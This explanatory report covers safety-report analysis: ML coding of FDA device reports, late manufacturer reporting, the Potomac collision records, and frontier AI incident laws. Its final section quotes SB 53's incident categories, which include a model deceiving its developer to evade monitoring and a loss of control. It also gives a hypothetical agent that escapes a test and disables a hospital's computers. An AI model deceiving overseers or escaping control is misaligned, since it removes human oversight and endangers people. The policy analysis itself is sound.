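If a model finds 60 of 100 reports of battery failure and mislabels 40 other reports as battery failures, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. The team calculated F1 for every label and took the unweighted average, so a rare problem counts as much as a common one.

The team's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the best overall score. GPT-5 received instructions and ten similar, already labelled reports with each new report.

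| Share of training reports with the label | Number of labels | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 144 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 481 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 348 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Under 0.01% | 181 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| **All labels** | **1,154** | **0.54** | **0.54** |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the small model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.08 when given only instructions and examples. But fine-tuning needs training examples, and each label in the rarest group appeared in fewer than 30 training reports. GPT-5 did much better than the fine-tuned model on these labels, though still badly. Rare labels may matter most to a regulator looking for a new kind of failure, so an agency might use a fine-tuned model for routine coding and a larger one to search for rare problems. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

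A tool that makes many mistakes can still save work if staff know which answers to doubt. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by discarding each model's least certain answers first and measuring how much better the remaining answers were. A score of 0 means this worked no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it worked perfectly. When the team prompted two models to state their confidence, the scores were 0.00 and 0.01. The scores rose to 0.60 and 0.54 when the team calculated uncertainty from the probabilities the same models assigned to their possible outputs.

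An agency therefore can't rely on asking a model how sure it is. Uncertainty calculated from a model's probabilities also worked poorly for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. These were generally the best prompted models on rare labels, but their median score for uncertainty was only 0.21. GPT-5's probabilities aren't available, so the team couldn't calculate its uncertainty this way.

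### Linking news reports to AI incidents

Matching reports to incidents in the AI Incident Database is much like finding duplicates in drug databases. Several news stories may describe one event, and editors link each new report to an incident by hand. The stories can differ in wording and facts. One entry concerns a warehouse robot that punctured a can of "bear spray", which news reports called "bear repellent". The entry lists 24 workers as taken to hospital, while one headline gives 54 as the number treated.

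In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. An encoder turns the new report and each existing incident into a list of numbers. The software then ranks the incidents by their cosine similarity to the report, which is 1 if the two lists, treated as arrows, point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table shows how often the right incident was among the top three suggestions for the 475 test reports.

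| Method | Right incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share | 58.4% |
| BM25 with extra search phrases from a language model | 70.4% |
| Best encoder, using only titles | 77.2% |
| Best encoder, using titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

The 98.2% probably overstates how well the software would do with future news reports. Incidents have almost five reports each on average, so the encoder had probably trained on other reports about many of the incidents in the test. In a separate experiment, the team added the training reports in date order. Accuracy was 92.1% with the first 571 reports, fell to 88.3% with 1,713 and ended at 95.3% with all 2,855. Russo and colleagues describe this as consistent improvement, which overlooks the fall.

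The test also left out a decision editors make all the time, whether a report describes a new incident. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. For a report of a new incident, the software would still suggest the three closest existing ones, and a hurried editor might accept one. The method looks very promising as an aid to an editor who can reject all three suggestions, but Russo and colleagues have yet to test it in the editors' daily work.

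### What regulators have in operation

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brings regulators, drug companies and academics together to write guidance on drug safety. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) covers the use of AI in monitoring the safety of medicines, and describes tools that organisations had already adopted:

| Organisation | Tools in routine use |
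|---|---|
| FDA | Finding duplicates in FAERS |
| EMA | Finding duplicates in EudraVigilance; screening scientific literature |
| Uppsala Monitoring Centre | Coding drug names, finding duplicates, predicting which drug-event pairs are signals, and clustering events in VigiBase |
| Swedish Medical Products Agency | Triage of incoming reports |
| Lareb, the Dutch drug safety centre | Predicting which drug-event pairs are signals; screening scientific literature |

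Some of these tools use only coded fields, not narratives. CIOMS discusses generative language models separately and says organisations had started to explore them. For example, FDA staff have tested summaries of FAERS narratives. The guidance came out on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working groups* page, so agencies may have adopted more tools since. The aviation studies above are research experiments, and in the procedure NASA describes for ASRS, two analysts still read every report.

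One of CIOMS's case studies shows how a system can be in use before the checks on it are complete. CIOMS doesn't name the agency involved, but the review tool it describes belongs to the FDA. To find duplicate reports, the software first rules out pairs that differ too much in details such as the patient's age or sex. It scores the remaining pairs on both coded fields and narratives, links those above a threshold and splits the linked reports into tight groups. Finally, it picks the most representative report in each group and marks the rest as duplicates.

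In an early test, the algorithm found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms. At least 95% of the pairs it flagged in each set were real duplicates. The developers improved it, and its F1 score exceeded 0.9 in some later tests on drug reports. By 30 July 2025 it had screened more than 30 million reports and was processing about 8,000 new ones a day.

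Staff can't confirm that many results by hand, and CIOMS acknowledges that the agency did not yet have a solid quality assurance plan. No one had studied how removing these duplicates would affect efforts to detect safety signals.

CIOMS bases the amount of human oversight on how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether a person checks the answer before anyone acts on it. Software that suggests a drug code to a coder therefore needs less oversight than software that closes cases on its own. EMA also favours a risk-based approach, and its 2024 paper on AI makes drug companies responsible for validating and monitoring the models they use.

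### Finding 100 urgent reports among 100,000

Suppose 100,000 reports arrive and 100 of them are urgent. A triage tool with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag 95 of the urgent reports and 1,998 of the other 99,900.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 4.5% of the flagged reports are urgent, but the tool would still save a lot of work. If 8,000 reports arrive each day and a first reading takes ten minutes, reading the flagged ones would take about 28 hours a day, or four people reading for seven hours each. Reading every report would take about 190 people.

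A developer could make the same tool look far more precise by testing it on 500 urgent and 500 ordinary reports. It would flag 475 of the urgent reports and 10 of the ordinary ones, for a precision of 98%. CIOMS warns that adding rare cases to a test set inflates precision, though developers often need to add them because a random sample would contain too few urgent reports. An agency should therefore ask what share of the test reports were urgent and recalculate the precision using the share among the reports it receives.

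The recall estimate is also uncertain. If the developer measured it on only 100 urgent reports, the true recall could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, so the tool might miss between 2 and 11 of every 100 urgent reports.

Finding the five missed reports is the hardest part. If staff read a random 1,000 of the 97,907 unflagged reports, they have about a 5% chance of finding even one. They would need to read about 44,000 for a 95% chance. Finding none in a sample of 1,000 is therefore weak evidence that the tool isn't missing anything.

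Staff could look for missed urgent reports more efficiently by reading those that scored just below the threshold. They could also search for keywords such as "died", or check whether the tool had flagged reports that later turned out to matter. CIOMS similarly suggests running an independent model alongside the main one. If staff eventually read the unflagged reports too, they will read the five urgent ones late, which is much better than not at all.

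If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 10%, the tool would find four more urgent reports and produce 7,992 more false alarms, about 2,000 for each extra urgent report. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what counts as "urgent". An agency might accept that many false alarms to catch a report of a contaminated vaccine that is still in use, but probably not to catch a report of a misprinted leaflet.

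The people who read the flagged reports will also make mistakes. After dismissing twenty false alarms, a tired reader may dismiss a real one. If the software flags 95 of 100 urgent reports and readers overlook 5% of those, the whole process finds about 90. CIOMS notes a similar problem when people check very accurate software, because they are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare.

Some reports don't contain enough information for anyone to sort them. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether language models can identify events that belong to the 29 kinds Minnesota requires health facilities to report. The possible responses are "reportable", "non-reportable", "uncertain" and a request for missing facts. "Uncertain" is correct only when the law or the official guidance leaves the question open. A triage desk could usefully adopt this distinction, because an analyst can phone the reporter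 for a missing date but can't resolve an ambiguous rule that way.

### Invented facts and missing ones

A language model can add details that the reporter never gave. If the woman's form had no dates, its summary might still date her jaundice to nine days after the first tablet. CIOMS warns that such errors can be coherent enough to mislead the person checking them.

An agency could make the model quote the passage that supports each fact, then use ordinary software to check that the passage appears in the report. This would catch invented quotations but not omissions. A summary that left out the paracetamol would pass, although the paracetamol might be the most important fact in the report.

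Searches can go wrong in the same way. In a test that CIOMS describes, GPT-4 turned plain questions into database queries. Only 8.3% of its queries passed when it had just the structure of the database, compared with 78.3% when it also had a document explaining the data. A query that runs but leaves out half the cases is more harmful than one that crashes, because the analyst gets a wrong count with no sign of a problem.

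Checking every output is safest, but it uses up much of the time the software saves. A drug company in another of CIOMS's case studies has used machine translation on case reports since 2021. Human translators still check every translation, although fewer than 10% now need correction, and the company is considering checking only a sample. Sampling seems reasonable for catching clumsy wording, but it could easily miss a rare but serious error, such as "stopped the tablet" translated as "started the tablet".

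### Old labels and new language

A classifier trained on past coding also learns the coders' mistakes. FDA coders assigned the labels in Agarwal and colleagues' data, apparently one coder to a report, and nobody has formally measured how often two coders would agree. Some labels originally came from manufacturers, which may have an interest in how a problem is described. If coders had always recorded battery fires as "overheating", a model that correctly recorded fires would score worse than one that repeated the coders' mistake.

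CIOMS recommends that several people label at least part of the same data, and that developers drop old labels made under outdated rules. The people who label test reports should preferably not know which model is being tested. Some apparent errors are harmless, because the model and the coder may have chosen different but equally reasonable terms.

Accuracy can also fall after an agency starts using a tool, because the reports change. A model trained before pilots began to write about "GPS spoofing", the broadcasting of false navigation signals, might classify those reports as ordinary equipment faults. New products, new reporting forms and revised dictionaries can have similar effects. Agarwal and colleagues tested models on reports newer than the training data, but they removed any label introduced after December 2023, so they didn't test whether models cope with new categories.

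CIOMS suggests keeping a set of reports with known answers and testing the software on them whenever it changes. That would catch a faulty update, but it can't reveal whether the language in newer reports has changed. Staff also need to label a fresh sample from time to time and compare the model's answers with theirs. An agency that cuts its expert staff because the software works well may later have too few people to do this checking. Agarwal and colleagues list this risk among their reasons for advising against using their data or methods for real regulatory work.

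### Confidentiality and machine-written narratives

Narratives contain medical details and admissions of error, so an agency has to know where the text goes when a model processes it. A language model might identify an unnamed patient by combining an unusual illness, a small town and a date with public information. CIOMS recommends assessing such risks before a system goes into use.

The drug company with the translation tool keeps it on a private cloud and removes personal details before translation. Russo and colleagues used small models and ran all their experiments on one workstation with a consumer graphics card. An agency could do the same without sending reports to an outside company.

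Software can help remove identifying details, but its mistakes are hard to judge from an overall score. CIOMS gives the example of "AF", which could be a patient's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Leaving it in may reveal who the patient is, but taking it out may remove the diagnosis.

Some narratives are written by software that turns the coded fields of a case into prose. Such a narrative may read like a doctor's account, but it contains nothing that wasn't already in the fields, so a reviewer learns nothing from finding that the two agree. CIOMS therefore wants organisations to disclose which parts of a report came from AI. Without that information, developers could also train new models on old models' output and treat it as human judgement.

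Agarwal and colleagues warn that reporters might phrase their reports to influence an automated decision. A manufacturer that knew a triage tool reacted to the word "fire" could write "thermal event" instead. Machine-written text would also make duplicates harder to find. When one program describes hundreds of different patients in nearly the same sentences, similar wording is weaker evidence that two reports are duplicates.

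## Reports that were filed but not analysed in time

Better software for reading narratives helps only if reports have arrived and someone acts on what it finds. For decades, manufacturers have sent many reports to the FDA's medical device database months late, and auditors have found that FDA staff were slow to read many of those that arrived.

### Who must report a device problem

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* covers manufacturers, importers, and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes. Their main duties are:

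| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
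| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Doctors, nurses and patients may report to the FDA but don't have to.

These deadlines can run one after the other. Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient too much morphine on Monday 2 March 2026, and the patient survives after a week in intensive care. The hospital has until 16 March to tell the manufacturer, which then has until 15 April to tell the FDA. The agency could first hear of the injury more than six weeks after it happened, even if both meet their deadlines.

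The FDA publishes redacted reports in MAUDE, its device database. Each report is classed as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and usually includes a narrative. MAUDE does not show how many devices are in use, and drug reports have the same gap. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (National Academies, 2011) describes the missing count as a limitation of most US programmes for monitoring devices.

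FDA officials say they "receive and review" 2 to 4 million device reports a year, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for Congress. Spending five minutes on each report would take roughly 90 to 185 people working full time. Officials also told the auditors that they had too few staff for their oversight work, so staff probably often review a report in much less time than it would take to read it. MedTech Dive notes that the audit covers a period before the large staff cuts of 2025.

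### How late the reports are

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each one, it compares the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
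|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late.

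About 7% of death reports arrived after the deadline, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD's share was 25.2%, Medtronic's 19.5% and Dentsply's 10.1%, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). BD told MedTech Dive that its reports were not delayed customer complaints. After an FDA inspection in March 2020, the company reviewed 2 million of its own service records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found there. This could help explain why two-thirds of all the late reports were more than six months late, but other companies still filed about 450,000 late reports.

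The study may understate the delays. It relies on dates that manufacturers supplied, so a company could make a late report look punctual by entering a later date. MAUDE doesn't mark which reports were due within five working days, so an urgent report that arrived on day 29 would count as on time. Events that manufacturers never reported don't appear. The researchers also couldn't tell why the reports were late or whether the delays had harmed anyone.

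### Summary reports outside the public database

For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers summarise familiar problems in periodic reports instead of filing each event separately. These "alternative summary reports" went into an internal database, not the public one, MAUDE. The FDA had a sensible reason, since its staff learn little from repeated accounts of a well-known fault. But doctors and researchers who searched MAUDE could not tell how many events were missing.

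In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million events in this way since 2016. For 2016, MAUDE had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions with surgical staplers, while the internal database had nearly 10,000 stapler malfunctions. A surgeon who looked up staplers in MAUDE would have concluded that they rarely failed.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of about 5.7 million events. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a higher risk class with stricter requirements. Manufacturers can still summarise certain malfunctions, but the summaries are now published in MAUDE. Some of them give the wrong number of events.

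### Deaths filed under another heading

If a patient dies while connected to a ventilator that lost power, the manufacturer should file a death report. If it files a malfunction report instead, the death may appear only in the narrative, which happens often, according to MedTech Dive. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Lalani and colleagues searched MAUDE's narratives for words that suggested a death and read a sample of the results. They estimated that close to a quarter of the reports in which a patient died were filed under another category.

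FDA staff prioritise death reports, so a death misfiled under another category waits in a far longer queue, and anyone who counts deaths by category will miss it. This should be one of the easier problems to fix, because software can search report narratives for deaths and send the matches to a person.

### Complaints that stayed with the manufacturer

In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down, and patients could breathe in the particles and fumes. An investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it alerted the FDA. The FDA later said that Philips had submitted only 30 reports about the foam between 2011 and April 2021, so the agency would have learned very little even if it had analysed each one on the day it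 arrived.

Philips said it had assessed complaints case by case and had recognised the significance of the problem only in early 2021. Many complaints are ambiguous when they arrive, since a patient who finds black specks in a tube may just have a dirty machine. But the rules leave that first judgement to the company that would have to pay for a recall.

The FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the breathing machines since 2021, according to CSPI's *The FDA rarely forces manufacturers to recall dangerous medical devices*. But most of the reports came after a well-publicised recall, and many people who use such machines are already seriously ill.

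Inspectors can find complaints that a company has not reported. GAO describes a 2023 FDA inspection of a company that made warming blankets for patients with hypothermia. Some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin, but the company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

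### Harm that surfaced outside the system

Surgeons used power morcellators to cut up fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb, and remove the pieces through small incisions. If a growth was an undiagnosed cancer, the blades could spread it through the abdomen. Morcellators had been on the US market since the early 1990s, but the FDA did not receive its first report of such a case until December 2013, after Amy Reed, an anaesthesiologist, learned that this had happened to her and began to campaign with her husband. In April 2014 the agency estimated that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids had an unsuspected sarcoma, and it discouraged use of the device.

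The morcellator had worked as designed, so surgeons had no broken part to report. The cancer might also come back months later, when another doctor was treating the patient. Hospitals still had to report serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. The FDA later inspected 17 hospitals and found that some had not met their reporting duties.

Essure was a metal coil that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes as permanent contraception. The FDA approved it in 2002. Women who suffered pain, bleeding and other problems found each other on Facebook and pressed the agency to act. The FDA held an expert meeting in 2015, required a prominent warning in 2016 and restricted sales in 2018, and Bayer stopped selling the device in the United States at the end of that year. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) found 4,994 eligible reports in MAUDE for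 January to October 2018 alone. By then the campaign and lawsuits were prompting many people to report, so the number is weak evidence of when the harm began.

### Few reports on software and AI

Software may have the same problem as the morcellator, because it can give a wrong answer without appearing to malfunction. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports on software-only devices between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million reports on all devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 reports to 823 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one report per device.

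Such low numbers could mean these products are safe, and many of them only help a specialist who makes the final decision. But if a program misses a small tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too. When the cancer is found a year later, nobody may think to file a device report about the software. People were probably more likely to file reports on the TruDi surgical system because a punctured skull base or a stroke is obvious within hours.

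### What auditors found inside the FDA

As early as 1997, GAO, in *Medical Device Reporting*, concluded that device reports were not giving early warning, because the FDA did not act systematically on the problems they described. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services looked again in 2009. The number of reports had doubled in four years, from 72,886 in 2003 to 150,210 in 2007, according to HealthLeaders. The inspector general found that analysts:

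- often took too long to read a report for the first time
- kept few records of their reviews
- could not link later inspections or studies to the reports that might have prompted them
- rarely acted when manufacturers or hospitals reported late

Hospitals and nursing homes sent 39% of their 2007 death and injury reports to the FDA late. They also have to send a yearly summary. At least 526 facilities should have sent one for 2006, but the FDA could produce only 220, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*.

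FDA Law Blog's *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (2010) argued that the FDA should end the duty to report malfunctions, since its analysts had read only a tiny percentage of the reports and nobody could therefore call them essential. The complaint about wasted work is reasonable, but reports can have value even if the FDA isn't using them. Malfunctions that hurt nobody are medicine's near misses. If several pumps stop without warning, it is worth knowing before one stops during surgery. The argument has also weakened since 2010, because software can now do much of the first sorting.

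The FDA told the inspector general that by the end of 2010 a new computer system would let staff record follow-up and spot late reports more easily, according to FDAnews' *CDRH Working on MDR Protocol in Response to OIG Evaluation*. RAPS reports that the inspector general later checked and found the agency still had not shown that it was working to reduce late reporting and under-reporting. Everhart and colleagues were asking for much the same enforcement 16 years after the original audit.

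GAO's 2025 audit suggests that the FDA is rarely the first to identify a defect. Manufacturers identified the problem in 3,788 (96%) of the 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and the FDA identified it in 145. These figures are an imperfect test of MAUDE, because manufacturers see complaints first and should catch most defects themselves. Reports have sometimes clearly helped. In 2022, after reports that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways, the FDA wrote to health care providers, and the manufacturer issued a safety notice two days later.

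### Proposed reforms and results so far

Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to send warning letters to late reporters and follow up on them, require manufacturers to enter the date on which they learned of each event, and perhaps publish a list of manufacturers or devices with many late reports. Requiring the date looks like the easiest of these, and it would deal with most of the 15.5% of reports that nobody can currently classify. Publishing names could discourage companies from searching their old records the way BD did. The FDA could avoid this by listing reports from such searches separately.

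According to an editorial published with the study, even a well-run reporting system can only supplement active surveillance, in which the regulator searches routine health records, as Sentinel does for drugs. Active surveillance would have had the best chance of detecting morcellated cancers because it doesn't depend on a surgeon linking the cancer to the device. The FDA has been planning such a system for devices, and GAO reviewed the plans in 2024, according to Citeline's *FDA To Expand Postmarket Surveillance Of Medical Devices*.

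The clearest result so far is that outsiders can now see the summary reports. There is much less evidence that the FDA reads reports sooner or that manufacturers send them on time. In 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services agreed with GAO's recommendation to plan how many staff are needed for device recalls. Merging the databases into AEMS will make searches easier but won't by itself add staff to read the reports.

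### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on a charted route, Route 4, which passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern bank that kept to the route's 200-foot limit could still be only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

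NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the records that already existed on encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | Period | Encounters | How organisations had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls | Airlines, unions and the FAA reviewed reports but did not identify the risk |
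| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls | The FAA used them to look for trends but missed this one |
| NASA's ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls | Anyone could search them |
| Radar data on the two main helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet | The FAA had not tracked such encounters |
| Radar data on airliners and helicopters | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height | Nobody actively monitored them |

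The 15,214 encounters are less alarming than they sound, because pilots may legally pass this close if they can see each other, and the radar data don't show whether they could. In 85 of them, though, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

The FAA also had software that flagged risky encounters for staff to review. It flagged 874 in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, though pilots and controllers had reported close calls in those years. Reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, but aircraft on Route 4 could come dangerously close to a collision even when the crew and controller followed every rule. Reviewers also did not normally look up the voluntary reports.

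Other organisations had only some of the data. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and collision-avoidance data, but had no access to the FAA's radar measurements. The Army had no reports of near misses around the airport, did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes and did not ask for the FAA's data. Its crews might not have known about some encounters, because a collision-avoidance alarm in an airliner doesn't alert the crew of a helicopter that lacks the equipment.

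A standard comparison between airports would have made this one look safer than it was. Crews near the airport received 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the onboard equipment doesn't issue these instructions below 900 feet on descent, and planes crossed Route 4 below that height.

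It is easier to find a pattern after a crash, when investigators know which airport and which kind of encounter to look for. Price (2026) acknowledges in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the NTSB's early figures conflicted, partly because there was no agreed definition of "too close". But controllers at the airport had identified the danger before the crash. After a near collision in 2013, a controllers' working group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. People in the agency had heard a specific warning and did not act on it, as had also happened with the phrase that misled the crew of TWA Flight 514.

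FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs. The agency closed the dangerous section of Route 4 in March 2025 and used radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports. Officials told CBS News that close encounters with helicopters at Las Vegas fell by 30% within three weeks of FAA changes there. That is too short a time to show a lasting improvement, but it shows how quickly an agency can use data it already has. The NTSB has also asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of them and tell everyone involved soon after each one. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners.

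### Measuring whether anyone reads the reports

The number of reports an agency receives doesn't show whether anyone uses them. The average time to first review can also mislead if it is calculated only from reports that have been read. If 1,000 reports arrive in January, and staff read 600 within five days and never open the other 400, that average will be under five days. The agency should instead publish the share of all reports that a person has read within, say, ten days, with separate figures for deaths, injuries and malfunctions. It should separately count reports that software closes without a person reading them.

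The backlog is the number of reports waiting for a first review. If 8,000 arrive each working day and staff review 7,600, the backlog grows by 400 a day. After 250 working days it reaches 100,000, or about 13 days' work. That wait is too long if any of the unread reports describe deaths, so the age of the oldest unread urgent report is a useful second figure. Averages can hide very long waits. 24x7 reports that the FDA took an average of 263 working days to close its most serious device recalls after manufacturers had completed them, but individual cases took from 11 to 882.

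An auditor could estimate the share of reports that were followed up by picking 200 at random and checking whether each has a recorded outcome, such as a call to the hospital, an inspection or a reasoned decision to do nothing. If 30 have no recorded outcome, the share without one in the whole database is probably between 11% and 21%. The FDA would have done badly on this test in 2009, when it couldn't link its inspections to particular reports.

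Reviewers can read a report and still miss the hazard if they apply the wrong test, as happened with the FAA's 874 alerts. Reviewers found no near collisions among them. If even 1% had been near collisions and reviewers had judged them accurately, the chance of finding none would have been less than 1 in 5,000. An agency should therefore track how often reviewers uphold alerts and have a second person recheck a sample of the dismissed ones.

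After each serious accident or recall, an agency can also search its files for the earliest related report and publish when that report arrived, when someone first read it and what they did. For the Washington collision, the search would lead back to the near miss of 2013 and the proposals that the FAA turned down. For morcellators, it would find nothing before December 2013. Faster reading could not have helped in that case, so the FDA would need to ask why no surgeon or hospital had filed a report earlier.

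## What frontier AI incident laws send to regulators

The FDA receives more device reports than its staff can read closely. AI regulators probably receive too few, because the first laws on frontier AI incidents require developers to report only a few kinds of very serious event. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has its own rules.

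### The four kinds of incident in SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
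- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk involves harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so only the last of the four kinds of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

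The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority can be the police or another public safety agency, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, so Cal OES might not hear of an emergency until the fifteenth day.

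California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but don't face this penalty. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, usually every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't say how thorough these assessments have to be, so a developer that does less thorough assessments has less to send.

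### What one report contains

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's internal test and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because the ambulance has to drive to another hospital. SB 53 requires four pieces of information, so the developer could comply with a report like this:

| Required field | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 1 March 2027 |
| Why it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing a death |
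| A "short and plain" description | During a security test, an AI agent reached the internet and disabled a hospital's computers |
| Whether it involved internal use of the model | Yes |

The list doesn't require the developer to name the model, whereas a drug report is invalid without a suspected product. The analyst might also not learn which safeguards the company had switched off for the test, how many agents took part, or whether earlier tests had produced milder escapes.

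A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. LawAI, a legal research institute that published *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* with proposed amendments to SB 53, considers this one of the law's main defects. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation. An analyst could call the company with questions, as NASA's analysts do with pilots, but the company could decline to answer.

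Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, even though an outsider could be the only source on an incident that a developer missed or kept quiet about.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. LawAI points out that the two offices can't share them with other developers that may have the same weakness. SB 53 leaves a gap between AI companies similar to the one between airlines in 1974, when United Airlines had no way to warn TWA about the Dulles approach.

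### New York, Illinois and the EU

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act) and finds that all three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a think tank, considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, tied reports to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so analysts in the two states will be able to compare reports, but New York's definition has the same gaps as California's.

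The EU AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The specific deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

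| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Contents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, any appropriate authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
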